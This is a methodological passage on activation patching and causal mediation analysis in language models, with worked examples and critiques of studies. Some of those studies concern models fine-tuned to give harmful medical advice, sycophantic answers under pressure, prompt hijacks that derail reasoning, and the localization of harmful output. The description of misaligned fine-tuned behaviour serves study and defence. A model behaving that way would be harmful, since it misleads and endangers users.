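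Some older studies add random noise to the vectors of the important words instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words for similar ones, using 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP blocks had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with swapped words. An investigator who used only noise could conclude that the model stores facts around that layer.

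Zhang and Nanda's evidence from GPT-2 small suggests that the noise also disrupts the model's normal operation. The heads that copy names normally put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct one. With swapped names, they still picked out the name that fit the new sentence. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda do not call the results from noise illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. They recommend swapping where possible because it gives the model an ordinary sentence to process.

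### Reading a sweep over layers and positions

A 28-layer model with a 100-token prompt has 2,800 places to patch in the residual stream alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises starting at this coarse level, then patching individual heads, MLP blocks or neurons where the first sweep finds an effect.

Abdelsalam and colleagues ran such sweeps on four models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two altered versions of each, so that the code contradicted the names or comments. In one pair, the code tests whether a number is even but is labeled "odd". The models' answers often followed the label rather than the code. The researchers then copied the residual stream between matching versions in both directions, one layer and one position at a time.

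Patching worked best in later layers at later positions in the prompt. At the changed words, it worked best around layer 2, with a median score of 1.01. At a few words between the changed words and the last token, such as the "0" in the test for evenness, it worked best around layers 10 and 11, with a median of 0.52. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, it worked best around layers 23 to 26, with a median of 1.00.

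The two scores near 1 are unsurprising. Copying the residual stream at the changed word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word, and copying it at the last token in a late layer is almost the same as copying the answer. The middle result is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee that a patch at "0" will have any effect.

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 multiple-choice questions in which a simulated jury of peers pressed the model to give a wrong answer. The pressure lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764. Copying the residual stream from unpressured runs into pressured ones had no detectable effect at layers 10 to 12. It raised the probability by 0.289 at layer 14 and by 0.668 at layer 16, and from layer 18 on it restored 96.8% of the lost probability. A patch at layer 18 or later carries over everything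 that earlier layers computed, so its high score doesn't show that those later layers cause the wrong answers. The rise between layers 14 and 18 is more useful for locating the cause. Within that range, separate patches showed an effect for attention and none for the MLP blocks.

How the results of a sweep vary by layer also depends on which tokens the patch covers. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) copied the original model's activations into a fine-tuned model that gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time, but only at the prompt tokens. Patching the early layers reduced misalignment more than patching the late ones. This is not surprising, because the answer tokens read from the prompt at every layer, and a patch at layer 20 changes only what they read in later layers. The paper calls the result weak but consistent evidence that the early layers help set up the misalignment.

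When single layers have little effect, some researchers patch several neighboring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that this typically produced a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects, and 75% higher in one setting. The layers may work together, or the joint patch may stop them from passing on unpatched information. In either case, the score measures the effect of the whole group, not just its middle layer.

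### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Path patching limits the effect to one connection, so researchers can find out how two components work together.

Suppose noising head A lowers the logit difference by 3. In one model, A adds nothing to the logit difference directly, but a later head B reads A's output and adds 3. In another, A adds 2 directly, and B reads A's output and adds 1 more. Patching A produces the same drop of 3 in both models.

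To test the connection from A to B, the investigator computes B's output using A's output from the safe run and B's other inputs from the unsafe run, then repeats the unsafe run with only B's output replaced by that value. The logit difference falls by 3 in the first model and by 1 in the second. Patching only the direct connection from A to the answer leaves the difference unchanged in the first model and lowers it by 2 in the second.

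This matters when a developer wants to fix the behavior. If all of A's influence goes through B, changing B would be enough, but in the second model it would leave two thirds of the effect in place. Path patching takes more work than ordinary patching because the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Zhang and Nanda note that patching heads one at a time missed important parts of the known GPT-2 small circuit, and that finding them all took path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

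### A study of harmful medical advice

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, used patching in both directions on a model that had learned to give bad medical advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model with 24 layers, on harmful advice that played down symptoms and discouraged people from getting help. Their test set contained 93 descriptions of urgent medical situations. They searched the answers for certain phrases to measure what share told the user to seek urgent care.

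Any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, so the researchers also trained a placebo model from the same starting point with the same settings, but on correct medical advice. They then compared the activations of the original and harmful models. The early layers had barely changed, and the largest difference was at layer 22. At each step of generating an answer, they replaced one model's layer 22 activation with another's.

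| Model | Patch | Answers recommending urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 29.0% |
| Harmful | None | 10.8% |
| Placebo | None | 36.6% |
| Harmful | Layer 22 from the original | 22.6% |
| Harmful | Layer 3 from the original | 7.5% |
| Original | Layer 22 from the harmful model | 10.8% |
| Placebo | Layer 22 from the original | 28.0% |

The first three rows are good evidence that the harmful content of the training data caused the drop. The harmful model recommended urgent care 18.3 percentage points less often than the original (95% interval 8.6 to 29.0). The placebo model's rate rose by 7.5 points, which could be due to chance.

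Patching the original model's layer 22 activations into the harmful model is noising, and it recovered 11.8 of the 18.3 points, or about 65%. The reverse patch is denoising, and it produced the entire drop. Taken at face value, these results mean that the harmful model's state at layer 22 is enough to make the original model behave just as badly, but replacing that state only partly repairs the harmful model. Partial backup would produce this pattern. For example, the two fine-tuned layers after layer 22 might shift the output toward delaying care even when they receive the original model's activations.

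The disagreement could also be smaller than it looks. The 95% interval for the 11.8 points runs from 2.2 to 20.4, which includes complete recovery. Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, and the patched rate was always between 22.6% and 23.7%. This consistency makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of training, but it is weaker evidence against chance in the choice of prompts.

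Other outcome measures give different results. When Ciaperoni and colleagues compared the wording of the two models' answers, the average similarity was 0.72. Noising raised it to 0.83 and denoising only to 0.79, so noising had the larger effect by this measure. An AI judge that scored the safety of the answers from 1 to 5 gave the original model 3.57, the harmful model 1.97 and the patched harmful model 3.73, which would mean that the patch more than reversed the loss of safety. A statement such as "layer 22 accounts for 65% of the harm" would therefore depend on the direction of patching and the outcome measure used.

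The controls are weaker than they first appear. Patching layer 3 did not restore the safe advice, which Ciaperoni and colleagues treat as evidence that the effect is specific to layer 22. But fine-tuning had hardly changed the early layers, so the layer-3 patch replaced an activation with a nearly identical one and left the other 21 fine-tuned layers to run as before. The patch would have failed almost regardless of what layer 22 does.

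The placebo control has a similar problem. The same layer-22 patch lowered the placebo model's rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, within a point of the original model's 29.0%. Because the rate did not rise, Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the patch acts specifically on the harmful change. The fall could be chance, but it would also happen if the patch made any model answer more like the original.

There is good reason to suspect this, since only two layers follow layer 22, and by that point the network has done most of the computation that selects the next token. Ciaperoni and colleagues dismiss patches at the final layer as trivial because they reproduce the other model's output, and a patch two layers earlier may nearly do the same. The experiment supports the claim that the difference between the models is present at layer 22 and affects the advice, but it doesn't establish that the harmful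 computation takes place there.

Their results for larger models are more informative on this point. In Llama-3.1-8B, they patched layer 13 of 32, leaving 19 later fine-tuned layers that could undo the repair. The patch still made the answers more similar to the original model's and brought the judge's safety score close to its original level. In Qwen3-4B, layer 15 differed most, but patching it sometimes produced garbled text, so they used layer 13 instead. This was sensible, but it means they chose which layer to report partly based on the patching results.

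Another way to narrow down the cause is to separate processing the prompt from generating the answer. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) had the original model generate answers from what a fine-tuned model had computed while processing the prompt. This was enough to produce the fine-tuned behavior for the habits and dispositions in the study, but new capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights during generation as well. The paper notes that earlier work on misaligned models had mostly copied from the original model into the fine-tuned one, so there is much more evidence about what such behavior requires than about what is enough to produce it.

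### Would a patch from an unrelated source work as well?

When a patch from a safe run restores a safe answer, it may have supplied the missing information or merely interrupted whatever was going wrong. If it merely interrupted the process, many other vectors would also restore the safe answer.

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, tested this on math problems. The hijacks were additions to the prompt that led a model to a wrong final answer while its written reasoning still looked fluent. One kind mixed a misleading riddle into the problem, and another put wrongly solved examples before it. Tai kept only problems that the model solved without the hijack and got wrong with it, then replaced the activation at one layer while the model produced the first token of its response. The table shows how often the model went on to reach the correct answer, over 100 problems in each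 column:

| Source of the patch | Llama3-8B, riddle | Qwen2.5-7B, riddle | Llama3-8B, wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem without the hijack | 45% | 40% | 70% |
| Random numbers of similar size | 42% | 42% | 52% |
| All zeros | 31% | 20% | 52% |
| Activation from a different layer | 50% | 25% | 12% |

For the riddles, random numbers worked about as well as the activation from the correctly solved problem. The difference was 2.7 points for Llama (interval −6.7 to 12.0) and −2 points for Qwen (−15 to 11). Random numbers contain no information about the problem, so the patch probably worked by disrupting the model's initial wrong approach, after which the model solved the problem in the normal way. Someone who had tested only the activation from the correctly solved problem would have seen a recovery of 40% or 45% and could easily have concluded that the layer stores the correct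 answer.

With the wrong examples, the matching activation did have an 18-point advantage over random numbers (8 to 28), though random numbers still accounted for most of the recovery. The advantage in this column also depends heavily on the choice of control. The matching activation looks much better when compared with an activation from a different layer, 70% to 12%. But random numbers also beat the other layer's activation, by 40 points, so the 12% must partly reflect harm done by that replacement.

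Tai also proves that no analysis of matching patches alone can settle the question, because any pattern of successes across layers is compatible both with a source that matters and with one that doesn't. The investigator therefore picks a layer using one set of problems, fixes that choice, and then compares the different sources on new problems. Fixing the layer matters because the layer that scores best in a small sample does so partly by luck. In the initial sweep of 30 Qwen riddle problems, the best layer recovered 60%. At the same layer, later samples of 100 gave 47% and 40%. When Tai split the sweep data in half at random, the two halves gave the same best layer in a third of the splits for Qwen's riddles and in none for Llama's wrong examples, although the best layers were in the same general region.

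These models are modest in size, and a wrong sum is only a stand-in for harmful behavior. In other tasks, the source of the patch clearly matters. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested whether models can set aside a word's usual meaning when the prompt calls for another one. Patches from the same test item closed nearly all of the gap, or more than all of it, in all five models, while patches from other items made the answers worse on average.

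Another kind of control keeps the source the same and varies which components are patched. Like Haseeb and Tahir's study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares patching the chosen heads with patching random ones. It also patches the chosen heads from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different words. If that works equally well, the heads carry information about the rule rather than the particular words. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) adds a control that patches a run with its own activations. If this changes anything, the patching procedure is faulty.

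## Causal mediation analysis: how much passes through a component

Causal mediation analysis divides an input's effect on the outcome into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that goes around it. Statisticians developed it for studies of people, but activation patching measures the same quantities inside a model. The formulas help explain why, in Ciaperoni and colleagues' study of medical advice, the same layer accounted for 65% of the harmful change when they patched in one direction and all of it when they patched in the other.

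### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease, so the drug may act both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. To isolate the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from a patient but giving them as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug.

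Researchers can rarely measure this in people, because they would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but activation patching makes it easy to measure in a language model.

Let $Y(i, m)$ be the outcome when the model processes input *i* while the component has the activation it would have on input *m*. Write *u* for the unsafe input and *s* for the safe one. Suppose the outcome measure is the logit difference between a dangerous dose and a safe one, and the four possible runs give these results:

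- The ordinary unsafe run: $Y(u,u) = 4$
- The safe input with the component's unsafe activation (denoising): $Y(s,u) = 1$
- The unsafe input with the component's safe activation (noising): $Y(u,s) = 1$
- The ordinary safe run: $Y(s,s) = 0$

| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | $Y(u,u) - Y(s,s)$ | 4 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE), from noising | $Y(u,u) - Y(u,s)$ | 3 |
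| Pure indirect effect (PIE), from denoising | $Y(s,u) - Y(s,s)$ | 1 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | $Y(u,s) - Y(s,s)$ | 1 |
| Interaction effect (INT) | $Y(u,u) - Y(s,u) - Y(u,s) + Y(s,s)$ | 2 |

The component accounts for 75% of the total effect when measured by noising and 25% when measured by denoising. Both figures are correct. The component adds 1 by itself, the rest of the model adds 1 by itself, and another 2 appear only when both are in their unsafe state. Only noising counts those 2 as part of the component's effect.

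The noising result is more useful to a developer who wants to stop the component from responding to the unsafe input, because that change would lower the outcome from 4 to 1. The denoising result shows how much harm the component's activation does in an otherwise safe run.

The names in the table follow the convention of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for what VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect, so the same phrase would mean 3 in one paper and 1 in another. It is safer to compare formulas than names, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas for the pure indirect effect and the interaction. In Pearl's convention, the direct and indirect effects here are each 1, which adds up to 2 rather than the total of 4. Pearl shows that they always add up to the total in linear models, but a transformer isn't linear.

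The gap between the denoising and noising scores can be as large as the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so Pearl's direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works. For a component like these proteins, denoising would give a score of 0% and noising would give 100%.

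Zero ablation and mean ablation measure something else, because researchers choose the component's value instead of taking it from the other run. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if researchers hold aspirin at the patient's untreated level, which is zero, but it has one if they give everyone a fixed dose of aspirin. Pearl calls this second effect a controlled effect, and its size depends on the dose the researchers choose.

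### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this framework to language models. They studied gender bias, mainly in five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.5 billion weights. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio when "nurse" is replaced with "man", about 93 here.

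"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" measured a neuron's indirect effect by running a sentence containing "nurse" with the neuron set to the activation it has when "man" replaces "nurse". It did this for 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the model links "she" to the nurse, it should assign a higher probability to the continuation "was caring". If it links "she" to the farmer, it should assign a higher probability to "was screaming". They swapped "she" for "he" and measured how much of the resulting change passed through each head's attention weights.

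A few heads accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, replacing the attention weights of 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as replacing them all. Across four sizes of GPT-2, matching the full effect took 6% to 8% of the heads on one set of sentences and 4% to 5% on another. In GPT-2 small, 4% of the neurons were enough.

The bias may be less concentrated than these percentages suggest. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so a small group can match the full set partly because the rest cancel one another out. In their main results for heads, Vig and colleagues also dropped sentences with a negative or small total effect. This left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

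The total effect in the profession experiment also measures more than bias. A perfectly unbiased model would have a ratio of 1 for the nurse, but it should still prefer "he" after "the man". If its ratio there were 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. Some of the neurons that carry the effect may therefore process ordinary grammatical gender, and removing them could damage the model's grammar.

The separate effects of the heads added up to within about 11% of the effect of replacing them all together. For the neurons in GPT-2 small, the sum was only 4.0, while replacing them all together had an effect of 112.3.

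Part of that gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If each of two neurons multiplies the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9, but together they have an effect of 99. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add up. The size of an interaction therefore depends on the outcome measure as well as the model. Vig and colleagues tried three other measures and found that their broad conclusions held.

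Noising and denoising also gave similar results for individual heads. When Vig and colleagues plotted one against the other, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and passed through the origin. They found this surprising in such a nonlinear model, and later work shows that the two methods don't always agree.

### Why a component's effect depends on the rest of the model

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement between noising and denoising to the residual stream. A head or MLP block adds its output to the stream, and the rest of the stream bypasses it. If *h* is the component's output and *r* is the rest of the stream, the next step receives only their sum, so the outcome is some function $\Psi(r + h)$. A patch changes *h* but leaves *r* as it was. Every head and MLP block has such a bypass, so choosing a different component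 doesn't avoid the problem.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for any such component,

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

The proof is to add the formulas for PIE and INT, which cancels $Y(s,u)$ and $Y(s,s)$ and leaves $Y(u,u) - Y(u,s)$, the noising effect. In Ciaperoni and colleagues' results for layer 22, noising recovered 11.8 percentage points and denoising produced all 18.3, so the interaction is about −6.5 points. They compared two models rather than two inputs, but the arithmetic is the same.

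The size of the interaction depends on how sharply the later computation bends. Suppose it squares whatever it receives, and *r* and *h* are both 1 in the unsafe run and 0 in the safe run. The ordinary unsafe run gives $(1+1)^2 = 4$, each mixed run gives 1, and the safe run gives 0, exactly as in the table. In general,

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B \qquad\quad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert$$

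Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in the rest of the stream, and $\bar{H}$ is the average of the second derivatives of $\Psi$ over the region between the four runs. In the squaring example both changes are 1 and the second derivative is 2, so the interaction is 2.

The interaction is therefore zero if either the component or its bypass is the same in both runs, or if the later computation is linear between them. It should usually be small when little computation follows the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report figures for GPT-2 small that fit this. The interaction is at most 0.021 logits for the three heads they list in the last layer, but reaches −2.281 for a head two layers earlier.

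The choice between noising and denoising matters much more in some settings than in others. Across the settings that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the noising and denoising rankings ranged from 0.10 (almost unrelated) to 0.996 (nearly identical).

### What each ranking misses

They looked more closely at GPT-2 small and the task from Zhang and Nanda's experiments, in which the model has to work out that John gave a book to Mary. An earlier study had identified the roles of 26 heads in this task. Some help detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and others copy "Mary" to the end. The earlier researchers had also removed whole groups of heads, so their findings provide an independent check on rankings of single heads.

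Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of sentences. In each comparison sentence, they replaced the names with three different ones, so that no name appeared twice. The table shows the effects of seven heads on the logit difference between the right and wrong names, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in parentheses.

| Head (layer.head) and role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
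|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, copies the right name | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6, copies the right name | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 9.0, backup for copying | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6, turns attention from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5, helps detect the repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4.11, helps detect the repetition | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
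| 10.7, pushes toward the wrong name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising hides heads with a negative interaction. Head 9.9 ranks 1st by effect under denoising but 12th under noising. Head 9.6 falls from 2nd to 142nd, so noising makes a head that copies the right name look harmful. Four backup heads that behave like these copying heads rank between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising. Following up only the top 14 heads from noising would miss all four.

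Ranking by the pure effect doesn't solve the problem, because it can underrate components that depend on others. Nine heads help to detect the repeated name, and noising ranks all nine in the top 26. Denoising ranks them between 19th and 139th, with only one in the top 26. Their output is useful only if later heads act on it, and restoring one of the nine in a sentence with no repeated name isn't enough to make that happen. Similarly, a head might recognize the trigger for a harmful answer but need other heads to produce the answer. Denoising one component at a time could rate that head as irrelevant.

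Running both sweeps is therefore worthwhile, as is following up any component that scores highly in either. This takes roughly twice as much compute as one sweep, and the difference between the scores gives the interaction without further runs. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that medical researchers should treat this quantity as information instead of a nuisance, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view for language models.

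Changing the comparison sentences can make the interaction almost disappear, but that doesn't necessarily improve the experiment. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a symmetric swap of names, the two rankings nearly matched. However, head 5.5, which had ranked second with the original comparison, was no longer in the top 26 under noising. Symmetry may also explain why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction among heads, since swapping "she" for "he" is a symmetric change too.

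These are also averages over 1,000 sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the average effect. The average can therefore be a poor guide to what a head did on a particular prompt, which is often what an incident investigator needs to know.

### Interactions between components

A negative interaction suggests redundancy, but it doesn't show which components back each other up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the backup heads were redundant with the three copying heads by ablating all three together and measuring the backup heads' effects again. A redundant backup head should have a larger effect once the copying heads are gone, but for three of the four backup heads that behave like copying heads, the effect changed by no more than 0.02.

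Other heads did take over. The effect of one head, whose interaction was only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another head went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 when present to raising it by 0.24. Both changes would have been hard to predict from single-head scores. Mueller (2024) had already warned in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that standard interventions can miss redundant causes like these.

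For two components A and B, noising them together gives

$$\text{effect of both} = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A,B)$$

where xINT is the change in one component's effect once the other has been ablated. A task about dates provides an example. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the second year should be later than the first. Ablating one early MLP block lowered the outcome measure by 0.374, and ablating the next one lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so xINT was 0.216. Each block partly covered for the other, and their separate scores understated how much they mattered together.

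The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets with two or more members, and each can have its own interaction. Researchers can't test them all, so they need a reason to group components, such as a shared role.

Whether a group of heads helps the model can also depend on which other heads are running. In the names task, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favor the right name when the circuit is intact, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they favor the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

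### Do late MLP blocks cause harmful output?

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) applied mediation analysis directly to harmful requests. They used six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, each with about 1 to 7 billion weights. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard collection. A language model wrote a harmless version of each by changing a few keywords. In one pair, the user asks how to make a bomb in the harmful prompt and how to make a cake in the harmless one.

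They patched activations from the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful one and calculated

$$\text{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert$$

Each *P* is a probability distribution over the next token, and $P^{*}$ is the distribution after the patch. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 to 2. The score is positive if the patch moves the harmful prompt's next-token distribution closer to the harmless prompt's.

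When Ganguli and Moraffah patched whole layers, the scores were near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. Late MLP blocks scored about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.01 in its base version. Attention blocks mostly scored near zero, except for a strongly negative score in the first layer. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that failures in late MLP blocks cause harmful output, and that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer acts as a gate.

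**The score doesn't measure harm.** Suppose a model starts its reply to the bomb prompt with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 90% of the time and with "Here" 10% of the time. For the cake prompt the figures are reversed, so the distance is 1.6. If a patch changes the bomb reply to 40% "I" and 60% "Here", the distance falls to 0.6 and the component scores 1.0. Ganguli and Moraffah would interpret this as the component contributing to harmful behavior. But the patch made the model less likely to refuse, so a more natural interpretation is that the component contributes to refusal.

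This is a serious problem for the paper's conclusion, since the harmless prompts were designed to avoid refusals. The paper treats the positive scores in late layers as evidence both that those layers generate harmful content and that they generate a refusal signal, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

Their closer look at one pair of prompts raises another doubt. The harmful prompt was "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb", and the harmless one asked for a book. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's most likely next token was "calor", which changed to "shelter" or "shell" after some of the patches. Ganguli and Moraffah see this as a bypass of the safety guardrails. A simpler explanation is that the model was finishing the user's sentence with ordinary phrases like "bomb calorimeter", "bomb shelter" and "bombshell". A chat model would probably do this if the prompt lacked the formatting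 that marks the end of the user's message. In that case, the model had not begun to answer, and the scores for this pair show which components help predict the word after "bomb".

The score also depends on how different the two distributions were to begin with. When Ganguli and Moraffah added AdaSteer, a defense that steers a model's activations, the average score across layers fell from 0.0119 to 0.0007. They took this as a sign of robustness, but the defense might only have made the model's next-token distributions for the two prompts more alike, leaving less difference for any component to mediate.

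A better outcome measure would cover the answer itself. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) develops mediation analysis for behavior spread across many tokens of a long response. A response-level measure matches harmful advice or instructions much more closely than a next-token measure does.

**The prompts differ in subject as well as harmfulness.** Other pairs swap firearms for computers, or exploiting software vulnerabilities for identifying them. A late MLP block that helps choose words about explosives or baking would score highly even if it had nothing to do with safety. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) shows that this concern is realistic. Toxicity appeared less localized in two language models when the analysis adjusted for the topic of the conversation.

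Pairs of harmless prompts would be an easy control. If late MLP blocks score just as highly when the pair is "cake" and "book", the original result reflects how models choose words in general.

**The whole-layer results look wrong.** Ganguli and Moraffah say they replaced all the hidden states at a layer with those from the harmless prompt. These hidden states are the residual stream at every token, and later layers receive nothing else from earlier in the network. The original prompt therefore has no other route to the output, as it would if only one head were patched. The model should then produce exactly the harmless distribution, so the second distance in the formula would be zero and the score would equal the full starting distance at every layer.

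Ganguli and Moraffah instead report scores near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last. A negative score should be impossible, because no distribution can be closer to the harmless one than the harmless one itself. They attribute the negative score to a collapse caused by disrupting the model's safety computation. A more likely explanation is that the code did something other than what the paper describes. It may have replaced only what each layer adds to the residual stream, or only the activations at some token positions. The results for separate MLP and attention blocks don't have to satisfy the same identity, so they could still be right, but readers have good reason to want the code checked before relying on them.

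A useful check for any patching study is to replace the complete residual stream, which should always reproduce the other run. If it doesn't, the procedure has a fault.

**The evidence doesn't show that a highly sparse set of neurons controls harmful behavior.** Ganguli and Moraffah divided each layer's MLP output into small blocks, for example 1,024 blocks of two numbers each, and patched one block at a time. The average scores were on the order of 0.0001, and most models had no significant peak in any layer. They infer sparsity because patching whole components had a significant effect and patching single blocks did not.

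If anything, this pattern suggests that the behavior is not controlled by a few neurons, because patching the right block should then have a large effect. An MLP effect of 0.15 spread evenly over 1,024 blocks would be about 0.00015 per block, which matches the reported size. Redundancy or interactions between blocks could also produce small individual scores. An average over blocks can't show whether the effect is concentrated, because it would be the same if one block had an effect of 0.15 and the others had none. Vig and colleagues used a more suitable test for sparsity. They patched growing sets of the highest-ranked neurons until they matched the full effect.

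Ganguli and Moraffah also tried a defense that steers the three highest-scoring layers toward harmless activations, and reported an improvement of about 4%. This only weakly supports their explanation unless steering other layers works less well.

Studies that use other methods also disagree about where harmful output comes from. *On localizing and deleting toxic memories in large language models* finds evidence of toxic memories in the early MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, using prompts that look innocent but lead to toxic text. This is a reason not to treat late MLP blocks as the general source of harm, though it doesn't directly contradict a result about openly harmful requests in newer models.

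*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (2026) provides better evidence that harmful generation depends on a small part of a model. It removed selected weights and found that a compact set of them serves many types of harm and is distinct from the weights behind harmless abilities. Because the experiment measured harmful content itself, it supports a claim about harm more directly than a change in the next token does. But a small set of weights can be scattered across many layers, so the finding doesn't imply that the cause is in the late MLP blocks.

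## When a successful patch gives the wrong explanation

A patch can change a model's behavior exactly as an investigator predicted and still suggest the wrong explanation of how the model normally produces that behavior. An ablation that changes almost nothing can also mislead. Careful measurement and large samples may not prevent these errors, because they come from how people interpret the results.

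### Patching one direction inside a component

A whole attention head or MLP block is often too coarse a target, so researchers also patch single directions. They replace the part of an activation that lies along a direction *v* (a vector of length 1) and leave the rest as it was:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{target}} + \big((a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{target}})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Researchers often find *v* with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can find such a direction even in a component that plays no real part in the behavior.

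A tiny network adapted from theirs shows how this can happen. Its output always equals its input *x*. An MLP block contains neuron A, whose activation is always *x*, and neuron B, whose activation is always 0. A bypass also carries *x* around the block. The output is 0 × A + 2 × B + bypass, so the block contributes nothing.

We now patch from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The neurons' activations differ by (4, 0) between the runs, and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (2, 2). The patch therefore changes the activations from (1, 0) to (3, 2), and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

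| Patch | Neurons A and B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Diagonal direction | (3, 2) | 5 |
| Both neurons in full | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Only the part of the diagonal that can affect the output (neuron B) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Neuron A differs between the runs but can't affect the output, while neuron B can affect the output but is the same in both. The diagonal patch adds half of A's difference to B, a change that would never occur in a normal run.

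This can happen in many dimensions of a real MLP block. Each block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for real cases in the task where GPT-2 small has to work out that John gave something to Mary. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference in favor of the right name, with the share of answers that flipped in parentheses. A 100% reduction would mean that the model on average favored neither name.

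| Patch | Layer 8 MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Entire activation | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

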